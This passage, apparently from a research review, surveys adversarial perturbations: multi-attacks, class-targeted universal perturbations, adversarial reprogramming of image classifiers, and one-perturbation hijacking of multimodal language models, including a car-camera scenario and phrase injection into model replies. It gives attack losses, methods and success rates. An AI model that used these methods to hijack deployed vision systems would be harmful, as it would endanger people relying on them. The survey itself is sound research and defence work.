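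In his reply, Fort objects that the re-evaluation used a weaker model, taken from a public demonstration. He tested a version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet152 and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure can't be compared directly with the 14%, because both the model and the attack were different. It is also an upper limit on the true robustness, since a better attack could lower the measured accuracy.

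Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence, because the altered pictures mislead people too, as two of them did in his lecture. This is a reasonable objection to treating every change of label within 8/255 as a mistake, but he doesn't report what share of the attacks it applies to, so we can't correct the scores for it. A fair correction would also have to cover the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard.

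The remaining dispute is about how much robustness the defence has. Fort concedes that it is vulnerable to adaptive attacks within the limit but calls its robustness "non-trivial". Zhang and colleagues' corrected figures, 11% and 14%, fit that description only in that they are above zero. They are far below the original claims, and the claim that the defence matches or beats the best adversarially trained models no longer has good support.

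Neither Fort in 2023 nor Megyeri and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model, although Elsayed and colleagues did reprogram one. A multi-attack on such a model would probably need a larger perturbation, but it is harder to predict whether the model's gradients would also be more alike across images. If they were, even a perturbation of unlimited size might convert only a few images.

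## Whole classes: moving one source class without moving the rest

Fort attacked a fixed list of images. An attacker can instead aim at a whole class. For example, they might try to find a perturbation that makes a classifier label every photocopier a castle without changing any other labels, then test it on held-out photographs. The class being attacked is the source class, and the class its images should move to is the sink class.

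The hard part is leaving everything else alone, because universal perturbations tend to push almost all images the same way.

### Shared directions and dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined how an untargeted universal perturbation changed GoogLeNet's labels for each ImageNet class. They drew an arrow from one label to another when most images of the first class ended up with the second label. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all of them pointed to the same label. Their algorithm doesn't target these "dominant labels". The researchers suggest that such labels occupy large regions of pixel space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

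They attribute the success of a single pattern to the geometry of the boundaries between labels. The shortest step from an image to the nearest boundary meets that boundary at a right angle. They compared these steps across many images and found them strongly correlated, with most lying close to a fairly small set of common directions. A perturbation along those directions can therefore move many images across nearby boundaries.

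*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar pattern. It stacks perturbations made for individual images into a matrix, whose singular values fall off quickly. Random mixtures of the five strongest directions, not tuned to any image, had an average fooling rate of 36%. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, derived shared directions from the network's hidden layers instead. They used a layer's Jacobian at a fairly small number of images to compute the pixel change that most affects the layer's output, and applied that change as a universal perturbation.

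The shape of the boundaries also matters. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), a follow-up from Moosavi-Dezfooli's group, reports that universal perturbations point in directions where the boundary bends towards the image, so a step in such a direction leaves the class region sooner than it would if the boundary were flat. Fawzi and colleagues had found strong curvature in only a few directions, so it makes sense that a universal perturbation would lie along directions that many images share.

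The attacker still has some choice of perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, all almost perpendicular to one another, by shuffling the images used in the search.

### The perturbation as the dominant signal

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied how an image and a universal perturbation affect each other in a network. (This group, led by Chaoning Zhang, is not the one that re-evaluated Fort's ensemble defence.) They compared the logits the network gives to the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

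The first test of the measure used pairs of photographs. In one example, VGG19 labelled the sum of two photographs "wood rabbit", the label it gave one of them. The sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with that photograph's logits and 0.19 with the other's. Across 1,000 random pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs 445 times, and the correlations correctly identified which one in 96% of those cases.

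Zhang and colleagues then added a targeted universal perturbation for the label "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits for the combined image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph alone. When they added moderate random noise instead, the correlation with the photograph's logits was 0.91. They conclude that the perturbation carries the dominant features and that images "behave like noise" to it. On close inspection, the perturbation contains shapes that resemble sea lions.

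When a perturbation was made for a single image, by contrast, the altered image's logits still correlated more with those of the original image than with those of the perturbation, even though the label had changed. The network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, and gave the target label only when the perturbation was combined with its image.

Fort's P must interact with each image, as a perturbation made for a single image does. A multi-attack can't work by dominance, because a perturbation that outweighed every image would give them all the same label. The same correlations would be easy to compute for a multi-attack, but Fort doesn't report them.

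The correlation plots in the main text all use one photograph on VGG19. A broader test better supports the idea that images are only background noise to a targeted universal perturbation. If that is right, it shouldn't matter which images the attacker uses to make the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations from ImageNet and from three unrelated collections, two of everyday objects and one of scenes, with an L-infinity limit of 10/255 and eight target labels. On GoogLeNet, an average of 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet test images reached the target label, depending on the collection. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so the background apparently has to resemble photographs in some way.

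These features are also fairly specific to one network. The "sea lion" perturbation made on VGG19 sent 76% of images to that label on VGG19 and 45% on the closely related VGG16, but only 0.01% on ResNet-152. Untargeted perturbations carry over much better. One that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made on VGG19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network they tried. The networks seem to be sensitive to some of the same disturbances, but they label the results differently.

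### What a linear classifier would allow

The difficulty of sparing other classes already appears in a linear classifier, where P changes each label's logit by the same amount on every image. Suppose, for illustration, that P lowers "photocopier" by 20 and raises "castle" by 8:

| Picture | Photocopier | Printer | Castle | Label after P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photocopier | 12 → −8 | 8 | 1 → 9 | castle |
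| A clear picture of a printer | 7 → −13 | 11 | 2 → 10 | printer |
| A less clear picture of a printer | 6 → −14 | 9 | 2 → 10 | castle |

Lowering the "photocopier" score doesn't change how the printer images are classified, because "photocopier" wasn't their top label. Raising "castle" can change it. The "castle" score has to rise by more than 7 to beat "printer" on the photocopier image, and any printer image where "printer" leads "castle" by less than that increase also gets classified as a castle. The attacker could prevent this by raising "printer" as well, but then the photocopier would be classified as a printer.

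So even a linear classifier allows a fairly selective attack if pictures of other classes have large enough leads. Successfully moving one class is therefore weaker evidence of nonlinearity than a successful multi-attack.

### The double targeted attack

*Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) moves images of one source class to a chosen label while suppressing the effect on other classes. It rescales the gradients so that neither goal outweighs the other. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose which classes to disrupt, but not which wrong labels their images receive.

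Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, let the attacker choose both the source and the sink. Their example is a pattern that makes a classifier read right-turn signs as left-turn signs and leaves its reading of other signs unchanged. The loss has one part for the source class and one for everything else:

L = L_source + α · L_other

The weight α sets how much importance the attacker gives to preserving the other classes' labels, and it is 1 in the main experiments. For images outside the source class, L_other is the cross-entropy between the network's output on the perturbed image and the image's original label, so it grows when P pushes the output away from that label.

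For a source image with original label p and perturbed logits z, the other part is

L_source = max(z_p − highest other logit, 0) + max(highest logit except the sink's − z_sink, −D).

The first term lowers the original label's score until it is no longer the highest. The second raises the sink label's score until it exceeds all the others by a margin D. After that, both terms are constant, so their gradients are zero and the image no longer affects the search.

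This limit on the loss is called clamping. Without it, the search could keep lowering the loss by making photocopiers ever more castle-like, at the expense of the other classes. Clamping also keeps a few easy source images from dominating the average. Fort's search had no such limit. Increasing D makes the attack on the source class more reliable up to a point, but the number of other images that reach the sink keeps growing almost in proportion to D.

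Each step of the search uses a batch with half its images from the source class and half from other classes. In a random ImageNet batch of 32 images, a given source class would appear only about once every 31 batches. Zhang and colleagues had tested the half-and-half method in *CD-UAP* by attacking five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100:

| Images used in the search | Accuracy lost on the five classes | Accuracy lost on the other 95 |
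|---|---|---|
| Random batches from all classes | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Random batches, with 19 times the weight on the five classes | 48.2 | 19.4 |
| Half-and-half batches | 48.8 | 17.3 |
| Only the five classes | 63.2 | 53.7 |

Extra weight works nearly as well as half-and-half batches, so the important thing is to balance the two groups. The last row shows that the attacker gets little selectivity by leaving the other classes out of the search.

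### How well it works on new images

Benz and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps with Adam and an L-infinity limit of 15/255, nearly twice the usual limit for small images. They made each perturbation from training images that the network classified correctly and tested it on held-out images. For each of five datasets, they chose ten source-and-sink pairs at random and attacked at least two networks. The table gives averages over pairs and networks.

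| Dataset | Source images that reached the sink | Other images that reached the sink |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 22% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 82% | 1.4% |
| Satellite images of land use (10 classes) | 95% | 29% |
| Household objects (98 classes) | over 99% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 16% |

The four networks in the ImageNet averages gave similar results, from 73% to 77% for the source class and from 14% to 18% for the others. Results varied more between class pairs. ResNet-50 classified 94% of perturbed photocopier images as "castle", but only 62% of theatre curtain images as "brass".

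A single pattern can therefore send three-quarters of the new images in a class to an unrelated label while affecting images from other classes much less. This requires the images in the class to share regularities.

Benz and colleagues' claim that the attack raises little suspicion is doubtful for ImageNet. The standard test set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. If an attacker added the pattern to all of them, the classifier would label about 38 of the 50 photocopier images "castle", along with about 8,000 images (16%) from other classes. Anyone watching the classifier's output would notice that about a sixth of all images were now labeled "castle". The 16% leaves out images that received some other wrong label, so the total disturbance may be larger.

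The claim is much more plausible for traffic signs, where only 1.4% of other images reached the sink. Benz and colleagues suspect this is because signs of one type look alike. If so, the attack is most selective when the images in the source class closely resemble one another.

They also made printable patches for VGG-16. Each patch is a conspicuous circle rather than a faint pattern over the whole image. One patch made the model label 96% of coffee mugs "chocolate sauce", but it did the same to 42% of other images. The other two patches they tested were about as unselective.

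### What it costs to protect the other classes

Benz and colleagues measured the effect of the protective part of the loss by removing it and repeating the attack on four of the pairs.

| | Source images that reached the sink | Other images that reached the sink |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with protection | 80.5% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet, without protection | 98.0% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with protection | 82.9% | 26.3% |
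| CIFAR-10, without protection | 99.6% | 98.7% |

Without protection for the other classes, a pattern made using only deer pictures causes the classifier to label almost every CIFAR-10 picture as a frog, as we would expect if the easiest solution is a dominant "frog" pattern that works on any picture. Protecting the other classes produces a somewhat weaker pattern whose effect depends more on what is in the picture.

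The attacker can set this trade-off with the weight α. For one pair from each dataset, the table shows the share of source images that reached the sink, then the share of other images that did.

| Weight α | Deer to frog (CIFAR-10) | Photocopier to castle (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% / 68.4% | 98.0% / 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% / 37.8% | 94.0% / 31.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% / 28.0% | 94.0% / 21.4% |
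| 2 | 70.8% / 15.3% | 90.0% / 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

With a weight of 2, the ImageNet attack still moves 90% of photocopiers, and it moves less than half as many other images as it does with a weight of 1. But photocopier to castle was the easiest of the ten pairs on this network, so the higher weight would probably reduce the success rate more for other pairs. At a weight of 10, the search no longer finds a perturbation that moves the source class.

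The trade-off also complicates the evidence for clamping. When Benz and colleagues replaced the clamped loss with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the share of other images reaching the sink rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of source images rose by only three points, so clamping clearly helps there. On ImageNet, cross-entropy also moved more images of both kinds, but lowering the weight on the clamped loss has the same effect. For photocopiers and castles, cross-entropy moved 98.0% of source images and 29.5% of other images, slightly better on both counts than the clamped loss with a weight of 0.5. The difference for the source class is only two images out of 50, so this pair doesn't settle which loss is better on ImageNet.

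Using more training images strengthened the attack but made it less selective. With 50 images per class, the ImageNet attack moved 50% of the source class and 2.9% of other images. With 1,000 images per class, those figures rose to 96% and 17.7%.

### Several source classes and several sinks

Benz and colleagues extended the attack to three source classes with one sink, for example sending wigs, photocopiers and flagpoles to "castle". Across four such sets and four ImageNet networks, the perturbation sent about 67% of source images to the sink, along with about 26% of other images. The figures for the single-source attack were 75% and 16%, so adding source classes seems to make the pattern less reliable and less selective.

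They also tried several source classes with several sinks, which is much closer to a multi-attack. They report only "limited success", give no figures and leave it for future work.

The linear classifier suggests why a second sink makes the task so much harder. With n source classes and n different sinks, a linear classifier allows at most one of the n! pairings, as with individual images. An arbitrary pairing therefore works only if the network responds differently to the same pattern on different classes. Li and colleagues returned to this problem in 2026 with multimodal models.

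### Combining perturbations for single labels

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, tried to build complicated attacks by adding together simple perturbations. They attacked classifiers that can give one picture several labels, such as "person", "vehicle" and "road". Such a classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so an attacker can remove "person" without having to replace it with another label.

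The attacker chooses a set of labels and wants a universal perturbation that makes the classifier get all of them wrong and leaves its other answers unchanged. The obvious method is to run a new search for each set, but with 25 labels there are already 53,130 sets of five. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead learn one perturbation uᵢ per label and add up the ones they need:

u = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

They then bring the total back within an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13/255.

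Perturbations learned separately don't combine well, so the method trains them for use in combination. At each step, it takes the perturbation for one label, adds a random selection of the others at random strengths, and adjusts it so that it still works on its own label. A second loss term penalises changes to labels whose perturbations are not in the mixture. The method also keeps the perturbations perpendicular to one another.

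The table shows the share of images successfully attacked on OpenImages, a large collection from which they used 100 labels.

| Labels attacked at once | New search for each set | Separately learned, added | Separately learned, best weights | Trained to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 29.6% | 49.4% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 13.4% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
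| 20 | 96.8% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% |

The trained perturbations nearly match a new search for each set of labels, although Mahmood and Elhamifar could test only a sample of the possible sets. When attacking 20 labels, the trained perturbations changed 1.7% of the labels they were meant to leave alone, compared with 1.5% for a new search. They were less selective on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where attacks on five labels changed about 10% of the others.

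Choosing the best strength for each separately learned perturbation helped only a little, so weak perturbations were at most part of the problem. Mahmood and Elhamifar mapped the planes spanned by pairs of perturbations and found a clear area where both labels failed only when the pair had been trained to combine. One possible reason is that a perturbation learned only to remove "person" can raise the logit for "vehicle" without penalty if the classifier already detects a vehicle. It then works against the perturbation meant to remove "vehicle".

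This method lets an attacker easily choose among a huge number of effects, but each combined perturbation is meant to have the same effect on every image that contains the chosen labels. A perturbation that removes "person" and "vehicle" can't remove only "person" from street scenes and only "vehicle" from beach scenes unless the attacker adds a requirement that depends on the scene.

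## Whole tasks: adversarial reprogramming

An attacker who wants to send several source classes to several sinks is choosing a rule for sorting images, and that rule can be an entirely new task. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues looked for one perturbation that would make networks trained to recognise ImageNet objects count squares or read handwritten digits. They called this adversarial reprogramming and the perturbation an adversarial program.

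Benz and colleagues had only limited success with several sources and sinks, but this attack worked well. The task was easier because the perturbation had no size limit and there were no other classes to protect.

### The frame and the table of labels

The pictures for the new task are small. The attacker places each one in the centre of a blank canvas of the size the network expects, then adds the same perturbation P, which fills the border like a frame:

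P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W holds the numbers that the search adjusts. M is a mask that equals 0 over the small picture and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies W and M entry by entry. Then tanh maps the result to between −1 and 1, the full range of pixel values for these networks.

The attacker also needs a fixed table that translates ImageNet labels into answers. Elsayed and colleagues used the first ten ImageNet labels. In the counting task, "tench" (a fish) means one square, "goldfish" means two, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

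For a small picture with correct answer y, the search minimises

−log p(h(y) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²,

where X is the canvas with the picture on it and h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for y. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second penalises large values of W to reduce overfitting. Elsayed and colleagues ran Adam for between 60,000 and 300,000 steps, far longer than Fort's searches of up to 1,000.

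After the search, the attacker only has to add the frame to a new picture and look up the returned label. The network's owner pays for nearly all the computation, so Elsayed and colleagues see theft of computing power as the most direct danger. For example, someone could use a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs and open spam accounts, or to run tasks that the service's rules forbid.

Unlike a disguised attack, reprogramming doesn't have to look harmless to a person. The frame can fill almost the whole image with strong colours, and the picture inside it doesn't have to be a photograph. The label "goldfish" is the attacker's code for "two", so it isn't a mistake here. Fort's attacker had to know the right answer for each new picture, but this attacker doesn't, because the program applies a rule learned from examples.

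### Results on six networks

Each counting image was 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares, placed at random on a grid with 16 positions. The image covered about 1.4% of the full canvas, which was 299 by 299 pixels. Elsayed and colleagues made a separate program for each network and task. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Network | Counting | MNIST digits | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
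|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 66.8% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 67.2% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 62.1% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 63.0% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 58.6% |

The counting results are weak evidence that the programs work on new images. There are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten squares on 16 positions, so the 100,000 test images must have included repeats, and the search had probably already used many of them. MNIST is a better test because its test digits are separate from its training digits. Accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one percentage point, so the programs hadn't simply memorised the training digits.

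The CIFAR-10 results are more modest. Elsayed and colleagues compare them to what an ordinary network without convolutions would achieve if trained for the task.

In the shuffled version, scrambling the digits' pixels destroyed the strokes and left patterns unlike any photograph. Accuracy rose on four of the six networks and fell slightly on the other two. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the new pictures resembling the network's training images. For digits, at least, it also seems to gain little from the network's ability to recognise shapes.

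Adversarial training did almost nothing to prevent reprogramming. An Inception V3 trained on adversarial examples still classified 97.5% of the test digits correctly when reprogrammed. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that such training protects against small changes to familiar images, whereas an adversarial program can make large changes and use unfamiliar images.

### Why one frame can sort thousands of digits

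The frame around an MNIST digit has about 266,000 adjustable values. With 1,000 labels, the linear dimension count shows that this is enough to guarantee an attacker free choice of labels for about 266 images. Yet the program for Inception V3 gave the right label to nearly 98% of the 60,000 training digits.

The count is for arbitrary lists of labels, but here similar images usually share a label. Two similar threes need the same label, and the frame probably changes the network's output for both in much the same way, so a program that works for one is likely to work for the other. Shuffling the labels among the digit images and repeating the search would test this explanation. If the explanation is correct, the new program should work for far fewer images. Elsayed and colleagues don't report such a test.

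Before the attacker adds the frame, the canvases differ only in the central 28 by 28 pixels, less than 1% of the area, so they form a tight cluster in pixel space. Adding P moves the whole cluster without changing its shape. The attacker has to find a P that moves the cluster to a place where the boundaries between the ten chosen class regions happen to separate the zeros from the ones, the ones from the twos, and so on.

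In a ReLU network, the frame helps determine which units are active, and so how much weight each pixel of the digit has in each logit. In a linear classifier, these weights are the same whatever the frame.

### Smaller, fainter and hidden programs

Elsayed and colleagues also tried to make the program less conspicuous. On Inception V3, very small frames and nearly invisible ones still worked, but with lower accuracy. In another test, they scrambled the digit and its program, scaled them down and added them to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The result looked much like the original photograph, but the network's label still indicated the digit, though less reliably.

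*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of frame size on accuracy. Reducing the frame's outer width from 224 to 64 pixels left about a fifteenth as many values to adjust. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 90% to 77% on AlexNet and from 91% to 71% on EfficientNet, a more recent network. These drops are small for such a large cut, so most of the values in a large frame seem unnecessary for this task.

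In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues hid text and DNA sequences in a photograph, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, or about 25/255. They replaced each word or DNA base with a small learned patch of pixels and arranged the patches into an image. Hiding this image in the photograph hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy on a DNA task, which went from 94.5% to 94.3%, but it lowered accuracy at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative from 93.3% to 81.3%.

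The table of patches stays fixed, but each text produces a different pattern, so the sharing is looser than in the earlier experiments.

### When reprogramming fails

Zheng and colleagues began by trying to reprogram a small network, trained to read handwritten Chinese digits, so that it would read Arabic ones. This failed, although the two tasks look alike. The same method worked on AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects in photographs.

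To explain this, they approximated the average loss as a linear function of P. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss for image i with respect to the values in the frame, and let g be the average of these gradients. Adding P changes the loss by about P · g. If every value of P must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is −1 wherever g is positive and 1 wherever it is negative. This lowers the loss by

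|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|,

where the terms are now the d entries of g. This sum is the L1 norm of g. It tends to grow with the number of values in the frame, and it shrinks when the gradients of different images have opposite signs and cancel. Zheng and colleagues measured how well the gradients agree by

r = (L1 norm of the average gradient) / (average L1 norm of the separate gradients).

The ratio is 1 if no two gradients have opposite signs at any pixel value. Zheng and colleagues state that gradients at right angles also give 1, but this holds only if they are nonzero at different pixel values. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, are at right angles and give 0.5. A set of 1,000 gradients in random directions would give about 0.03.

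They tested 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. The table groups most of them.

| Network trained on | New task | Accuracy | r after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Arabic or Chinese digits | 90–98% | 0.19–0.21 |
| ImageNet (AlexNet) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 0.11 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 45–49% | 0.09–0.14 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 19–22% | 0.05 |
| Nothing (random weights) | Arabic or Chinese digits | 9–29% | 0.03–0.06 |

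Accuracy after the search had a correlation of 0.98 with r, but r measured before the search had no significant correlation with accuracy. The two attempts to make Chinese-digit networks classify Arabic digits both failed, even though they started with the highest values of r, above 0.9.

Zheng and colleagues point out that before the search, the networks tend to give most of the blank-framed digits the same few labels. The gradients can then point in similar directions, away from those labels, but moving that way does nothing to tell the digits apart. Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after the search is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. By then, the attacker can measure the accuracy directly.

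The linear approximation also leaves out the hardest part of the task. A frame could lower the average loss considerably just by making all ten chosen labels more likely on every image. That would also work on a linear classifier, which no one can reprogram. So agreement between gradients may help the search make progress, but it can't be the whole explanation.

In the experiments, reprogramming worked best when the network had learned a complicated task from a large, varied collection of images and the new task was simple. Similarity between the old and new tasks didn't help, since accuracy with a blank frame was close to chance even where training the frame later raised it to 98%.

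### How much does training contribute?

Elsayed and colleagues found that most untrained networks were hard to reprogram. Five of the six architectures reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on MNIST, while ResNet V2 50 reached 93%. They concluded that the original training matters, but also suggested that the low accuracies might simply come from badly scaled random weights.

Englert and Lazić tested that explanation. Their networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed a single batch of 50 random-noise images through each network to give the layers realistic averages, but left all the weights random.

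They tried two ways of combining the digit with the program. The first used the original frame, and the second enlarged the digit to fill the canvas and blended it with the program, giving the digit a weight of about 5%. The table compares MNIST accuracy for the four architectures that both groups tested. The frame results are for a digit about a tenth as wide as the canvas, close to the original layout.

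| Network | Trained, frame | Untrained, frame | Untrained with noise averages, frame | Untrained with noise averages, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |

The first two columns come from Elsayed and colleagues and the last two from Englert and Lazić, who averaged five runs. Bad scaling seems to explain much of the earlier failure with random networks. Trained networks still did better in every row, and the results for random networks sometimes varied widely between runs. Training therefore makes reprogramming more accurate and reliable, but reprogramming can work without it.

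A theorem by Englert and Lazić supports this in a much simpler setting. Their networks have d inputs and a single layer of k ReLUs, where k is no larger than d. The first-layer weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the output weights are all the same size, with random signs.

The new task has two classes, modelled on the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Each class has a typical image, and the two are exact negatives of each other. Each example is a copy of its class's typical image, with each pixel flipped with probability 1/2 − τ. With τ = 0.1, this flips 40% of the pixels on average. The task gets harder as τ approaches zero, where the two classes become indistinguishable.

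According to the theorem, the expected accuracy can approach 100% as d grows, provided that 1/τ grows more slowly than √k and the length of the images grows more slowly than d/√k. A wider network can therefore handle a harder task, but only with less intense images. The theorem guarantees that a suitable program exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

They also prove that training can make reprogramming impossible. Suppose the network's original training images are so well separated that any two from the same class have a positive inner product and any two from different classes have a zero or negative one. If training continues forever, every hidden unit ends up pointing in one of two directions, one for each class, or drops out.

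The network then compares only two numbers, so a program can do little more than favour one label over the other. If the new task points the wrong way relative to those two directions, accuracy falls to about 50% with any program. The theorem covers only a table fixed in advance, so an attacker could avoid this result by swapping the two labels after seeing the task.

ImageNet training is very different from these conditions, but the theorem may help explain why networks trained on Chinese digits were so hard to reprogram. A network that has learned only a simple distinction may respond to its input in too few ways to support a different one.

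The cross-modal results are also mixed. On Yelp reviews, Neekhara and colleagues' reprogrammed ResNet-50 scored barely higher than a classifier that only counts words, which scored 92.5%. The learned patches may account for most of the ResNet-50's performance on that task.

Detecting splice junctions, where coding and non-coding stretches of DNA meet, is a better test of the network because the order of the bases matters. A classifier that counts single bases scored 51%, and one that counts short sequences scored 72%. The reprogrammed ResNet-50 scored 94.5% with its trained weights and 49% with random ones. But even on this task, the need for training depends on the architecture, since Inception V3 scored 91% with random weights, four points below its trained version.

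### From attack to adaptation

Researchers now often use the same technique to adapt models to new tasks, under the names model reprogramming and visual prompting. *BlackVIP* (2023) notes that adversarial reprogramming and visual prompting began with different motives, but both adapt a model without changing its architecture. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), a survey, argues that this kind of adaptation is possible because models are sensitive to their input, which security researchers consider a weakness.

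Reprogramming is attractive partly because it leaves the original model intact, so the model can still perform its old task, and because the user doesn't need the model's weights. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes earlier work that reprogrammed models using only repeated queries and got better results than ordinary retraining when data were scarce. The method also has security uses. *ReproMIA* (2026) applies it to membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data.

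*Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) replaces the single shared pattern with several. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Other researchers have focused on the table that translates the model's outputs into new labels.

In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) leave the frame untrained, at its starting values. They run each training image through the model once and record all 1,000 logits. They then average each logit over the images in each new class and measure how the logits vary together within classes. From these figures, they derive a linear rule for the new labels using linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method.

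The table shows average accuracy over 12 tasks on a ResNet-18.

| How the new labels are read from the logits | Training of the frame | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixed table | 200 passes through the data | 27.2% |
| One-to-one table, updated during training | 200 passes | 40.6% |
| Linear layer, trained with the frame | 200 passes | 56.3% |
| Linear discriminant rule | none | 68.6% |
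| Linear discriminant rule | up to 20 passes | 69.3% |

The first three rows come from earlier work that placed the pictures in the frame at different sizes, so part of the improvement may come from the layout. In another test, the perturbation covered the whole picture and the picture sizes matched. In that test, the trained linear layer scored 60.8%, and the discriminant rule scored 69.1% without training the perturbation.

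These results suggest that the logits for unaltered pictures already contain much of the information needed to tell the new classes apart. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) suggests something similar, since its method for adapting CLIP reduces to a single linear classifier after training.

The first row of the table also shows that the 2018 recipe works much better on some tasks than on others. With a random fixed label table, a trained frame reached 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, within the range Elsayed and colleagues had reported, and 74% on photographs of house-number digits. But it reached only 11% on flower species and 0.9% on car models, which have many more classes.

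Training the perturbation still helps most on pictures unlike the photographs the model was originally trained on. In Li and colleagues' tests with a perturbation covering the whole picture, up to 20 passes of training raised accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7% on house numbers and from 75.9% to 84.5% on traffic signs. On nine of the other ten tasks, including flowers, training made no difference at the precision they report.

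## Multimodal models: a different answer for each kind of scene

A reprogrammed classifier sorts images by the attacker's rule, but its answers are still ImageNet labels that the attacker has to translate. A model that writes text can give the attacker's answers directly. In *Semantic Router*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Li and colleagues looked for one perturbation that makes such a model give a different chosen answer for each kind of image. They wanted it to work on held-out images too, which Fort's multi-attack wasn't designed to do. (This group, led by Changyue Li, is not the one behind *You Only Reprogram Once*.)

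In *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) target multimodal large language models, which take an image and a written prompt and write a reply one token at a time. In the first version of the work, they imagine an attacker who sticks a frame of coloured noise onto a car's camera before the car sets off. Whenever a certain kind of scene comes into view, the model gives the answer the attacker chose for it, such as "plastic bag" for a pedestrian.

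A semantic-aware universal perturbation is a pattern whose effect depends on what the image shows. Benz and colleagues had only limited success with several source classes and several sink classes. But an attacker using a semantic-aware perturbation, as in reprogramming, can set the permitted pixels to any colour and doesn't have to preserve the model's predictions for other classes.

### The frame, the corners and the exact match

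Li and colleagues attacked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They had white-box access to each. The perturbation was either a frame 6 pixels wide around the image or a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in each corner. These sizes are for an image of 300 by 300 pixels, and they scaled them to suit each model. The pattern replaces the pixels it covers:

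altered image = x · (1 − r) + P · r

Here r is 1 in the permitted area and 0 elsewhere. The frame is plainly visible, but it covers only about 8% of the image, and the corners cover less than 2%.

For each test on ImageNet, they drew classes at random and gave each class a one-word target naming another category. They made the perturbation from 50 images per class and tested it on 20 others. The prompt was always "Describe this image". An attack succeeded only if the model's reply matched the target exactly.

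Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, show that an attack's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. They tried to make four open models include a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", in their replies. They made 21 noise patterns with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, added each one to seven pictures, and compared 6,615 pairs of replies with and without the noise. The wording changed noticeably in 66.4% of the pairs. Content related to the attacker's phrase appeared in 50 replies, or 0.76%, and the phrase itself, or a very close match, appeared in two.

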